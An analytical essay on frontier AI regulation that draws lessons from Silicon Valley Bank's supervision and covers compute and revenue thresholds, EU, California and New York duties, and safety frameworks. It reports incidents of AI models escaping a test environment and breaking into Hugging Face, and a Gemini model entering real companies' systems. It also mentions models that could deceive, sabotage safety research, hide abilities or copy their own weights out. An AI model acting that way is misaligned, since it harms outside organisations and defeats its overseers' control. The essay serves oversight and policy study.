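A supervisory team of 15 or 20 people cannot recheck everything in a bank with thousands of employees. Supervisors depend on the bank to check itself, and they judge how well it does so against a division of labour known as the three lines. The business units that take risks are responsible for managing them. A separate risk function measures those risks and challenges the business. Internal audit examines whether both are doing their jobs. For a statistical model, usually the business builds it, the risk function validates it and the auditors assess the validation without repeating it. The internal team and board committee in the White House accord of September 2026 resemble this arrangement.

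All three lines were weak at SVB. The financial risk group tended to collaborate with the business when it should have challenged it. Internal auditors had reported incorrect data and poor governance in the interest-rate models since December 2020, but lacked the standing to get them corrected. The chief risk officer left in April 2022, after supervisors and the bank both concluded that the post needed someone with more experience. The search for a successor lasted until December, and in the meantime a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the risk function.

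### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. Most of the deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. The bank grew past $200 billion in assets within a few years and put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Clients were also drawing down their balances that year. The bank announced a restructuring on 8 March 2023, depositors rushed to withdraw on 9 March, and the bank failed on the morning of 10 March.

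The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings to SVB since 2019. Of the 31 still open when the bank failed, 12 were urgent. Thirteen concerned computer systems, data or information security, while six concerned liquidity and only one concerned interest rates. The 31 open findings may overstate how many problems the bank had not fixed, because supervisors can be slow to close a finding. Campbell (2026), in *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*, reports that an inspector general found delays of "several months" in updating records after banks had resolved an issue.

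The table compares when evidence of SVB's main weaknesses reached the supervisors with what they did about it.

| Weakness | When supervisors had evidence | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Interest-rate risk, including breaches of the bank's own limit | Examinations in 2020, 2021 and 2022 | One finding, in November 2022; a full examination planned for the third quarter of 2023 |
| Poor management of liquidity risk | Examination that began in August 2021 | Six findings on 2 November 2021 |
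| Weak board, risk management and internal audit | Late 2021 | Three urgent findings on 31 May 2022; lower ratings on 17 August 2022; a memorandum of understanding still in draft in March 2023 |
| Shortfalls in the bank's liquidity stress test | Summer 2022 | No finding before the bank failed |

Once supervisors began an examination, they could write findings fairly quickly, and the liquidity findings took about three months. The ratings took much longer. In October and November 2021 the SVB team considered a deficient grade for governance. A previous team, responsible for smaller banks, had rated the bank satisfactory as recently as May, and officials decided they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade. They postponed the rating, carried out another examination and issued the lower grade nine months later. The memorandum of understanding then went back and forth between lawyers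 and supervisors in San Francisco and Washington and at the California state regulator. It was due for another round of review when the bank failed, almost seven months after the downgrade.

### Knowing and acting

The supervisors knew enough about SVB's governance to act. They had written that its board, risk programme and auditors were ineffective, yet they let the bank keep taking the same risks while it worked on fixing these problems. The Federal Reserve says they could have recommended an enforcement action with temporary safeguards, such as limits on risk, extra reports to the board or an independent review.

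On liquidity, the supervisors had the figures but misjudged them. Their findings of November 2021 led SVB to build a better stress test. The new test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days at the end of August 2022, and of roughly $23 billion over 90 days at the end of September. Since 1 July, a regulation had required SVB to hold enough liquid assets to cover the first 30 days. Both the bank and its supervisors described the 30-day gap as "operational", meaning that the bank owned the assets but had not arranged ways to turn them into cash fast enough. In their August ratings letter, the supervisors still called the buffer sufficient.

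In October SVB changed the test's assumptions, which cut its estimated 30-day cash need by about $13 billion but added no cash. Supervisors knew of the changes and planned to assess them in the horizontal review early in 2023. On 1 December SVB's supervisory team warned senior officials in a memorandum that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession. The horizontal review was heading towards an urgent finding when the bank failed.

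Supervisors never examined SVB's interest-rate risk closely enough. While SVB was in the programme for smaller banks, one examiner had two or three weeks to cover both interest-rate risk and the investment portfolio, and sometimes liquidity and model risk too. Supervisors give more time to subjects with poor ratings or open findings. Interest-rate risk was rated satisfactory, so a shallow review one year helped to justify another the next. For most of the two years to October 2022, SVB breached its own limit on how much value it could lose if rates rose. In April 2022 it changed its model to assume that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the modelled risk without changing the securities it held. Supervisors had heard about the proposed change in January and recorded no concern. An AI developer whose model crosses a danger threshold could similarly be tempted to revise the test.

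Supervisors also asked for the wrong kind of fix in their findings. One of the two urgent liquidity findings required SVB to develop a plan for better risk management. SVB worked on plans, hired new risk officers, and produced an analysis of its gaps for the board. None of the findings required it to raise cash or sell securities. The Federal Reserve concluded that SVB had treated some serious risks "more as a process to fix" than as a threat to its survival, and that supervisors had concentrated too much on requirements and too little on the underlying risks.

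The supervisors were hesitant for several reasons. Staff told the review team that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising one, although no formal policy required this. In 2021 supervisors told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff had also shrunk by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%. When SVB reached $100 billion in assets, it came under a new supervisory team and stricter standards at the same time. Supervisors had not prepared for this, partly because senior officials did not want them to apply the stricter standards early. The size thresholds in frontier AI law could produce similarly abrupt changes.

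This explanation is disputed. Michael Barr, who led the review, became the Federal Reserve's head of supervision in July 2022, and the review partly blamed changes made before then. Much of the delay in 2022 and 2023 came after he arrived. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, found that the approach used for smaller banks had not evolved as SVB grew. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general was more critical of the supervisory staff than the review was, and did not blame a less assertive culture set from above. The staff interviews are evidence of such a culture, but people who failed to act had an obvious reason to mention pressure from their superiors.

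Long before 2018, supervisors had been slow to act on risks they knew about. A 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, written after the financial crisis, criticised "a focus on recognition of risks rather than actions". In 2011 the inspector general reviewed 35 bank failures and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but acted too late to reverse the decline. Both studies began with banks in trouble, so they cannot show how often supervisors act in time, but they make it hard to blame SVB's failure on one set of officials. Faster action might not have saved the bank, since depositors left faster than they had from any large bank before.

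### The dispute over findings about process

US regulators have since narrowed the grounds for a finding. The OCC and FDIC issued a final rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), on 27 August, and it took effect on 2 November. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) summarises the new definition, under which an unsafe or unsound practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also be likely, if it continues, to materially harm the bank's financial condition or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, unless the damage has already happened.

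The test for a finding is similar, but a violation of banking law or regulation is also enough, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, an examiner will have to connect the finding to objective facts and a material financial risk, and a defect in a policy or procedure is no longer enough on its own. The FDIC is reviewing older findings issued under its own categories and will either convert or close them. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

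The OCC (2026) presents the rule as a way to put material financial risks ahead of policies, process, documentation and other non-financial matters. Michelle Bowman, who now heads supervision at the Federal Reserve, has drawn a similar lesson from SVB, saying that the Federal Reserve took its "eye off the ball" (American Banker, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*). The list of open findings lends this some support, since 13 were about technology and data and only one was about interest rates.

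The American Action Forum, a policy group that supports the change, argues that it should reduce overreach by examiners, make findings more consistent and lower compliance costs. But the group doubts that much will happen unless the culture among supervisors changes too. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) notes that the OCC released its internal manual on findings for the first time, which makes the agency's standards easier to check.

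Barr, who is still a Federal Reserve governor, had already said in June that recent moves to weaken regulation and supervision would increase risks, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s Barr Warns Bank Deregulation Threatens Financial Stability* (2026). In a speech covered by Campbell (2026) in *Fed's Barr*, he warned that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could produce a credit "sugar high" that encourages excessive risk-taking.

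The two sides also disagree about the history of the 2023 bank failures. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* announces a new study that Bowman had long wanted, to be done by an outside firm, Starling. In a February letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators feared that the study would shift the blame for SVB away from the deregulation that Bowman had supported. A July letter, also from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites a report that the contractor had asked for more time and new terms.

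SVB provides evidence for both sides. A finding about process led to the better stress test, which revealed the shortfall. Under the new standard, an examiner in November 2021 would have had to link SVB's poor testing to a material financial risk at a time when supervisors thought the bank had plenty of liquid assets. The finding about the board would have been even harder to justify, because the bank was profitable. But by the summer of 2022, SVB had a large shortfall and was apparently breaking a regulation. Either fact would probably support a finding under the new standard, but supervisors issued none under the old one.

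The new rule therefore addresses the complaint that examiners were looking at the wrong things, but it does little about their reluctance to act and may increase it by requiring more proof. A similar standard would be especially awkward for frontier AI. A developer's documents can reveal weak testing or poor security long before anyone is hurt, but an official who first had to demonstrate a material risk of catastrophe would have trouble writing any finding.

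## Working out which developers and models are covered

Unlike a bank, which knows it has a supervisor because it cannot open without a charter, a frontier developer has to work out for itself whether a law applies. If it gets this wrong, the authority may never hear from it. The developer should first calculate the computing power used to train the model, then check its revenue, and then check whether anyone outside the company will use the model. The answers determine whether it must notify an authority or register with one.

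### The legal tests

| | Training compute | Annual revenue | Model used only in-house | First filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^25 FLOP | No test | Disputed | Notification to the Commission within two weeks |
| California | More than 10^26 | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | Covered, for large developers | No registration |
| New York | More than 10^26 | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | Covered, for large developers | Disclosure statement by 1 January 2027 |
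| South Korea | At least 10^26, with two further conditions | No test for the safety duties | Probably outside, because the act covers businesses that provide AI | Results of safety measures, sent to the science ministry |

The EU threshold, in Article 51 of the AI Act, creates only a presumption, whereas California and New York use fixed thresholds. A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it, for example because many businesses use it.

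South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a decree. Under the decree, the safety duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and its risks could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. These two conditions require judgment, so a developer over the threshold can still dispute that the duties apply.

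### Counting training compute

A common estimate of the computation needed to train the usual kind of language model is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. About two of the six operations predict the next token, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the estimate includes only these active parameters.

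Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost ten times the EU threshold, which the model would pass about a tenth of the way through training. It is 4% below the threshold in the two US states.

Suppose the developer then trains the model further to improve its reasoning, using another 5 × 10^24 operations. The total rises to 1.01 × 10^26. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), the count includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". SB 53 has the same clause, so the developer now has a frontier model in both states. It may have become a frontier developer earlier, because New York's definition includes anyone who has started training such a model and "intends to use" enough computing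 power to exceed the threshold.

The developer is over New York's threshold by 1%, which is much less than the likely error in the estimate. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models tolerate an error of 30%. An error of that size would not change the answer in the EU, but it could in New York, because the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26.

The result can also depend on which computing the developer counts. In reinforcement learning, a model writes practice answers and then learns from them. By the same rule of thumb, writing the answers takes two operations per parameter per token and learning from them takes six, so writing accounts for a quarter of the computing if the model learns from everything it writes. A developer that left out the writing would add only 3.75 × 10^24 operations and reach 9.975 × 10^25, just under the threshold. New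 York's wording, which counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, probably includes the writing, but neither state's act specifies how to measure computing.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list more questions about what counts toward a compute threshold. They ask whether a developer should count computation twice if a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, whether an experimental technique counts if it brought no improvement, and how to treat a model that goes on learning after release. They warn that two states with the same threshold could answer differently, so that a model would be a frontier model in only one of them. These questions matter more now. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, the usual view was that initial training took about 99% of the computation. By mid-2025, according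 to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers put later training at 10% to 20%.

An official can roughly check the result from the hardware. If 50,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed, they need about 56 days to perform 9.6 × 10^25 operations. A developer that reported this total after running the same chips for four months would need to explain the discrepancy. A developer this close to the threshold would be sensible to treat itself as covered and keep its calculation.

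Most companies that use frontier models have none of these duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* advises that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts, licenses or builds applications on other companies' models. It is less clear whether a company becomes one by fine-tuning someone else's frontier model. New York's definition counts the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that a company adding a little training of its own does not inherit the original developer's total. But the definition also counts the original training run, so it could be read the opposite way. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

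### Revenue around $500 million

The states' $500 million test counts the combined gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, including business unrelated to AI. The statutory wording is "in excess of" $500 million, so a company with exactly $500 million is not large, although Davis Wright Tremaine describe the test as $500 million or more.

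Suppose the developer in the example earned $480 million in 2026. In 2027 it would have to publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model in New York, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If it had earned $520 million, it would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report, send DIGIT internal-use summaries, and register. These extra duties would also apply if the developer earned $480 million and a sister company earned $40 million. A small laboratory also counts as "large" if a big technology company controls it, although the act does not define control.

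The line also affects enforcement. In the New York State Senate's text of the act, the clause that lets the Attorney General seek penalties applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer must still report an incident, but that clause provides no fine for failing to do so.

A growing company would take on all the heavier duties at once, on 1 January after the year in which its revenue passed the threshold. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors handled a similar jump in requirements badly, and a developer that expects to pass the threshold would benefit from drafting its framework the year before.

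### Release and internal use

Under New York law, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not count. Counsel Stack's copy of the Californian definition has the same wording. A developer can therefore send an unreleased model to an outside testing firm without publishing a transparency report. But if it gives the model to ten selected customers for their own work, it has deployed the model and must publish a report.

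A developer that keeps a model in-house does not have to publish a transparency report for it, but the other duties still apply. A large developer's framework must cover internal use of its frontier models, and the developer must also produce summaries specifically about that use. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, including a model that only the staff of a Manhattan office can use. The act exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in New York, as well as Empire AI, a state research consortium.

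### Notifying and registering

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or of learning that it will meet it. Developers reserve computing power well before a large run, so the two weeks will usually begin before training does. The developer in the example could not wait until its model had been trained on the first four trillion tokens. The notification must include information showing that the model has met the threshold. A developer that wants to rebut the presumption of systemic risk makes its case at the same time. The Commission publishes a list of the models it regards as posing such risk.

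California has no equivalent step. New York's disclosure statement is mostly about the company. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out what a large developer must file:

- its identity, every name under which it does business, its main address and the address of each New York office;
- if it or its ultimate parent is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more, and everyone who did so in the past five years;
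- if it or its parent is publicly traded, only those who own 50% or more;
- three contact persons, the first of whom is responsible for receiving officials' inquiries.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. A private company that often raises money may therefore have to file more than once in two years, since a new investor with a 5% stake would presumably be a material change. Large developers share DIGIT's costs pro rata, though the section gives no basis for calculating each share.

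DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and EconoTimes reports that large developers must register by 1 January 2027. A company near the $500 million threshold will find it hard to tell whether it is covered, because the relevant year ends the day before the deadline and its accounts will not yet be audited. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. Outsiders will be able to see that a company is absent from the list, but not whether it missed the deadline or concluded that it was below a threshold.

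### Does the AI Act reach unreleased models?

Unlike the two state laws, the AI Act does not expressly cover models that a developer uses only in-house, and incidents in 2026 made it urgent to settle whether they are covered. Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic and OpenAI had already made similar disclosures, including one about a July incident at OpenAI. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that a developer's duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

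Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the matter was less settled. Gori describes the Act as product legislation built around placing things on the market and putting them into service. Article 2 mentions both steps for AI systems, the products that contain models, but only placing on the market for general-purpose models. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also supports a narrow reading. In the text on ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, the duties for these models apply "once" they are on the market. The copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya also excludes models used before then solely for research, development and prototyping.

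Supporters of wider coverage rely on other sentences in the same recital. One exempts a developer's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) combined the two, so the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

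A recital can help interpret an article but cannot create a duty by itself, so supporters also need an argument from the articles. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) offers one. The Act treats a model as available on the market if someone supplies it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. The Act does not define that phrase, but the EU's deforestation regulation does, and its definition includes goods for use in a trader's own business. The Commission's guidelines also give a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market.

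Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes a different argument. Companies normally build a model into a larger system before their staff use it. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the Act's definition of putting into service includes supply for the developer's "own use in the Union".

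The argument from integration seems stronger than the comparison with a law about timber and cocoa, but it still relies on a recital to extend it from systems to models. It also depends on the meaning of "in the Union", which Pistillo considers unsettled. A model that staff in a European office can use probably qualifies, but one used only inside a developer's San Francisco offices may not.

The Commission's position is easiest to defend for a model that its developer intends to sell in Europe. Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, developers should assess such a model's risks throughout its life, including before release. The period before release can be long. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

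The case that the Act applies is weakest for an accident during testing of a model that has not been deployed, even internally. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service, and Pistillo accepts that this probably covers work before internal deployment. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as deliberate testing outside a laboratory or simulation, which does not fit well with an accident involving a model that was meant to stay inside one. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and a company that uses a model only to design its successor might try to rely on this exemption.

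Even if the duties apply, the Commission's power to withdraw a model from the EU market has no effect on a model that is not on that market. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs, but told Soares that it could restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". Until a court decides, a developer that expects to pass 10^25 FLOP still has good reason to notify, because not notifying would go against the published view of the authority that can fine it.

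### Covering models or covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by making the law apply to companies instead of models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one.

Critics of compute thresholds argue that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved through reinforcement learning and by computing for longer before it answered. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer could also run hundreds of small models together. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer at the frontier. A law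 that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

Some risks come from how a developer operates rather than from any particular model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Medicines do not usually change this way after they leave the factory, so regulating them product by product makes more sense.

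Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to a spending threshold. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, but the law has long dealt with such tricks by looking at who controls whom, as New York's affiliates clause does for revenue. The harder objection is that dangerous abilities might spread to developers far behind the frontier, which spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for those developers. This gap does little to support compute thresholds instead, since a model that is cheap to train will often fall below 10^26 operations too.

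Spending would also be awkward to define. The sample definition depends on whether research aims at abilities comparable to "typical human cognition", and companies would argue about which salaries and chips to include. But company accounts, unlike training runs, are already routinely audited.

California and New York combine tests based on the model with tests based on the company. One large training run brings a company within the law, its revenue determines which duties apply, and the duties extend to security and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that a mixture of this sort might be a sensible intermediate step. But revenue is a weak substitute for spending. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells almost nothing would have only the lighter duties in New York, while the $1 billion spending test would cover it in full.

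The mixture also keeps the problem of deciding when a changed model counts as a new one. They hoped to remove it by having companies report at regular intervals on everything they are training or using. New York requires a new transparency report for each "substantially modified" model and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial.

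## Writing a safety framework that can be enforced

The first substantial document a large frontier developer has to write is a safety framework. California and New York require one by law. In the EU, a developer of models with systemic risk writes one if it follows the voluntary Code of Practice. In all three places the developer chooses its own thresholds, so an official's chance of finding a breach depends largely on how the developer words them.

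### What goes into a framework

The state requirements are short. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats them almost word for word. A developer must describe how it uses recognised standards, sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, reviews those thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and brings in outside assessors. It must also describe how it updates the framework, secures unreleased model weights, responds to incidents, makes sure its staff follow the framework, and manages the risks of internal use.

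The Code's safety and security chapter is much longer and more demanding. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it online.

| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | High-level description, with reasons for the thresholds | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic |
| Risks | Four named risks, plus any others the developer identifies | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
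| Thresholds | Measurable, with at least one the model has not reached | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
| If the risk is unacceptable | Developer may not proceed | Whatever the framework provides | Whatever the framework provides |
| Readers | AI Office sees the full text; the public sees a summary where necessary | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions; DIGIT may consider requiring a copy |
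| After a change | Changelog, and full text to the AI Office within five business days | New text and justification published within 30 days | New text and justification published within 30 days |

The Code names four risks: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. For each risk, the developer defines tiers of model capability. At least one tier must be beyond the current model, because thresholds that the latest model has already passed do not constrain the next one. The developer also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning. The developer must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for errors, such as a test that missed some of the model's capabilities.

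Under the Code, developers test a model at trigger points they set themselves, such as after a certain amount of training, and carry out a full assessment before putting it on the EU market. The two states require no particular test. In any framework, loose wording about which updates require new tests can make it hard to tell whether a developer has kept its promise. Google's framework provides for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google first said its evaluations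 of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and then said it had carried out additional ones. Gallagher suspects that the update ran on a new model. Even if it did not, the words "material increase" don't make clear whether a jump of that size on a reasoning test counts.

The Code's rules on safeguards are firmer than the states'. A signatory's safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them, whether by retraining the model or by jailbreaking it (wording requests to get around its refusals). The framework must also outline which safeguards each tier requires. A Californian framework that provided only for "appropriate safeguards" above a threshold would cover the topic, but an official would learn very little from it.

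To protect model weights, a signatory names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and any outside group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Insiders include AI models that might copy themselves out of the company. The signatory has to include foreign governments only if it expects them to try to steal the weights. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download.

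The Code's rules on responsibility resemble the three lines of defence that bank supervisors look for. One way to satisfy the Code is to have a board committee oversee risk, make the executives who run research and products responsible for managing it, have an executive who runs neither monitor it, and have an internal auditor or similar person check the arrangement. An official could verify most of this from an organisation chart. The states ask only for "internal governance practices".

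A signatory must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Since the notification is due within two weeks, a company new to the rules may have only six weeks to finish. It must review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner after an event such as a serious incident, and the review must record each time the company did not follow the framework, and why. The two states also require a yearly review, but not a list of lapses. A developer can still use one document for both systems, and METR (2025) has published a template that combines the requirements of the Code and SB 53.

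### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Suppose a developer writes in its framework that an outside tester will examine every frontier model before release. Neither California nor New York requires this. But both states require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so if the developer releases a model that no outsider has examined, it breaks the law and risks a civil penalty. If it had written only that it "aims to" use outside testers, the same release probably wouldn't have broken the law.

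The developer might also announce that outsiders had tested the model. Both states prohibit a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly misread its own framework could therefore have a defence for saying that it had complied, but the duty to comply has no such exception.

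The developer could instead delete the promise. If the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the justification, and the acts do not specify what a good one would contain. They also do not require the developer to publish before the change takes effect, so it could apparently work under the new text for almost a month before anyone outside the company had read it. A cautious developer would publish first, because until then the public and the courts can see only the old framework.

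### The Code of Practice and its signatories

A developer that ignores its own framework violates the law in California, but not automatically in the EU. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it does not mention a framework. The framework comes from the Code, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which describes one way of meeting these duties. If a signatory ignored its framework, an official would probably have to show that the company had also failed to assess or reduce a risk in order to establish a breach of the Act.

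According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), companies that decline to sign the Code miss out on the legal certainty that signatories get. This certainty is limited, because the Code's objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The main benefit of signing is knowing in advance what the AI Office will look for.

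Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that have probably never trained a model near the threshold for systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only five to 15 companies.

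xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list, and leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were still missing from the later one.

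Companies that do not sign the Code have the same duties under the Act and must show by other adequate means that they meet them. The European Commission applies this to xAI for transparency and copyright, and to Meta for every area the Code covers. Meta could offer its own published framework as part of its case, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that the framework's thresholds and safeguards meet the Act's requirements. This route could suit a company with a better method than the Code's, or one that wants to prolong the dispute, since officials have to understand an unfamiliar document before they can find anything wrong with it.

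### The allegation against OpenAI

The first public test of California's rule came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Under that framework, OpenAI cannot release a model rated "high" until it has safeguards in place, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI described several safeguards, including automated monitoring and a scheme that reserves advanced capabilities for trusted users.

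The Midas Project argued that under the framework, a "high" rating for cybersecurity also calls for safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing the model without them.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It had explained this reading in the safety report it released with the model. Its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged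 that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and according to Gallagher the commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. None of these critics could settle the question, and no independent body exists to do so before a release. OpenAI's weakest point is probably its timing. If it knew that the sentence could be read in two ways, it could have amended the framework and published its reasons before the release, as the 30-day rule intends. Instead, it explained the sentence in a model's safety report, which left the binding text unchanged.

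The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that the models had worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that this was clearly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident makes the February defence hard to reuse for the newer models, but it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February, since different models were involved.

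The same article describes the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, while the February article treats OpenAI's commitments as legally binding. Both are partly right, since OpenAI chose its own thresholds and SB 53 now requires it to follow them.

### Rewriting one threshold

The July break-in also drew attention to a vaguer part of OpenAI's framework, the "critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems. It also reaches it if it can devise and carry out an entirely new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

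Several experts told Nolan that the models had crossed this threshold. Johnston agreed that they had on a plain reading, but conceded that OpenAI could dispute it, since the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have included the most severe kind. How many systems count as "many" and what counts as "well-defended" are also open to dispute. OpenAI did not say whether the models met the threshold, but promised a technical report after a review.

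An official could find the following version breached. The numbers are only illustrations.

> A model is at the critical level if, with its safeguards switched off and no human help after the first instruction, it takes control of at least 3 of the 20 test systems in Annex A by exploiting flaws that were not publicly known. It is also at the critical level if it breaks into any outside organisation's computers and uses such a flaw at any stage. The chief risk officer, who has no role in research or products, will record a decision within five working days of learning of either event. If the officer records no decision by then, the model counts as critical. The company will immediately stop training the model, and will use it only for safety testing, until the board's risk committee confirms in writing that every safeguard in Annex B is working.

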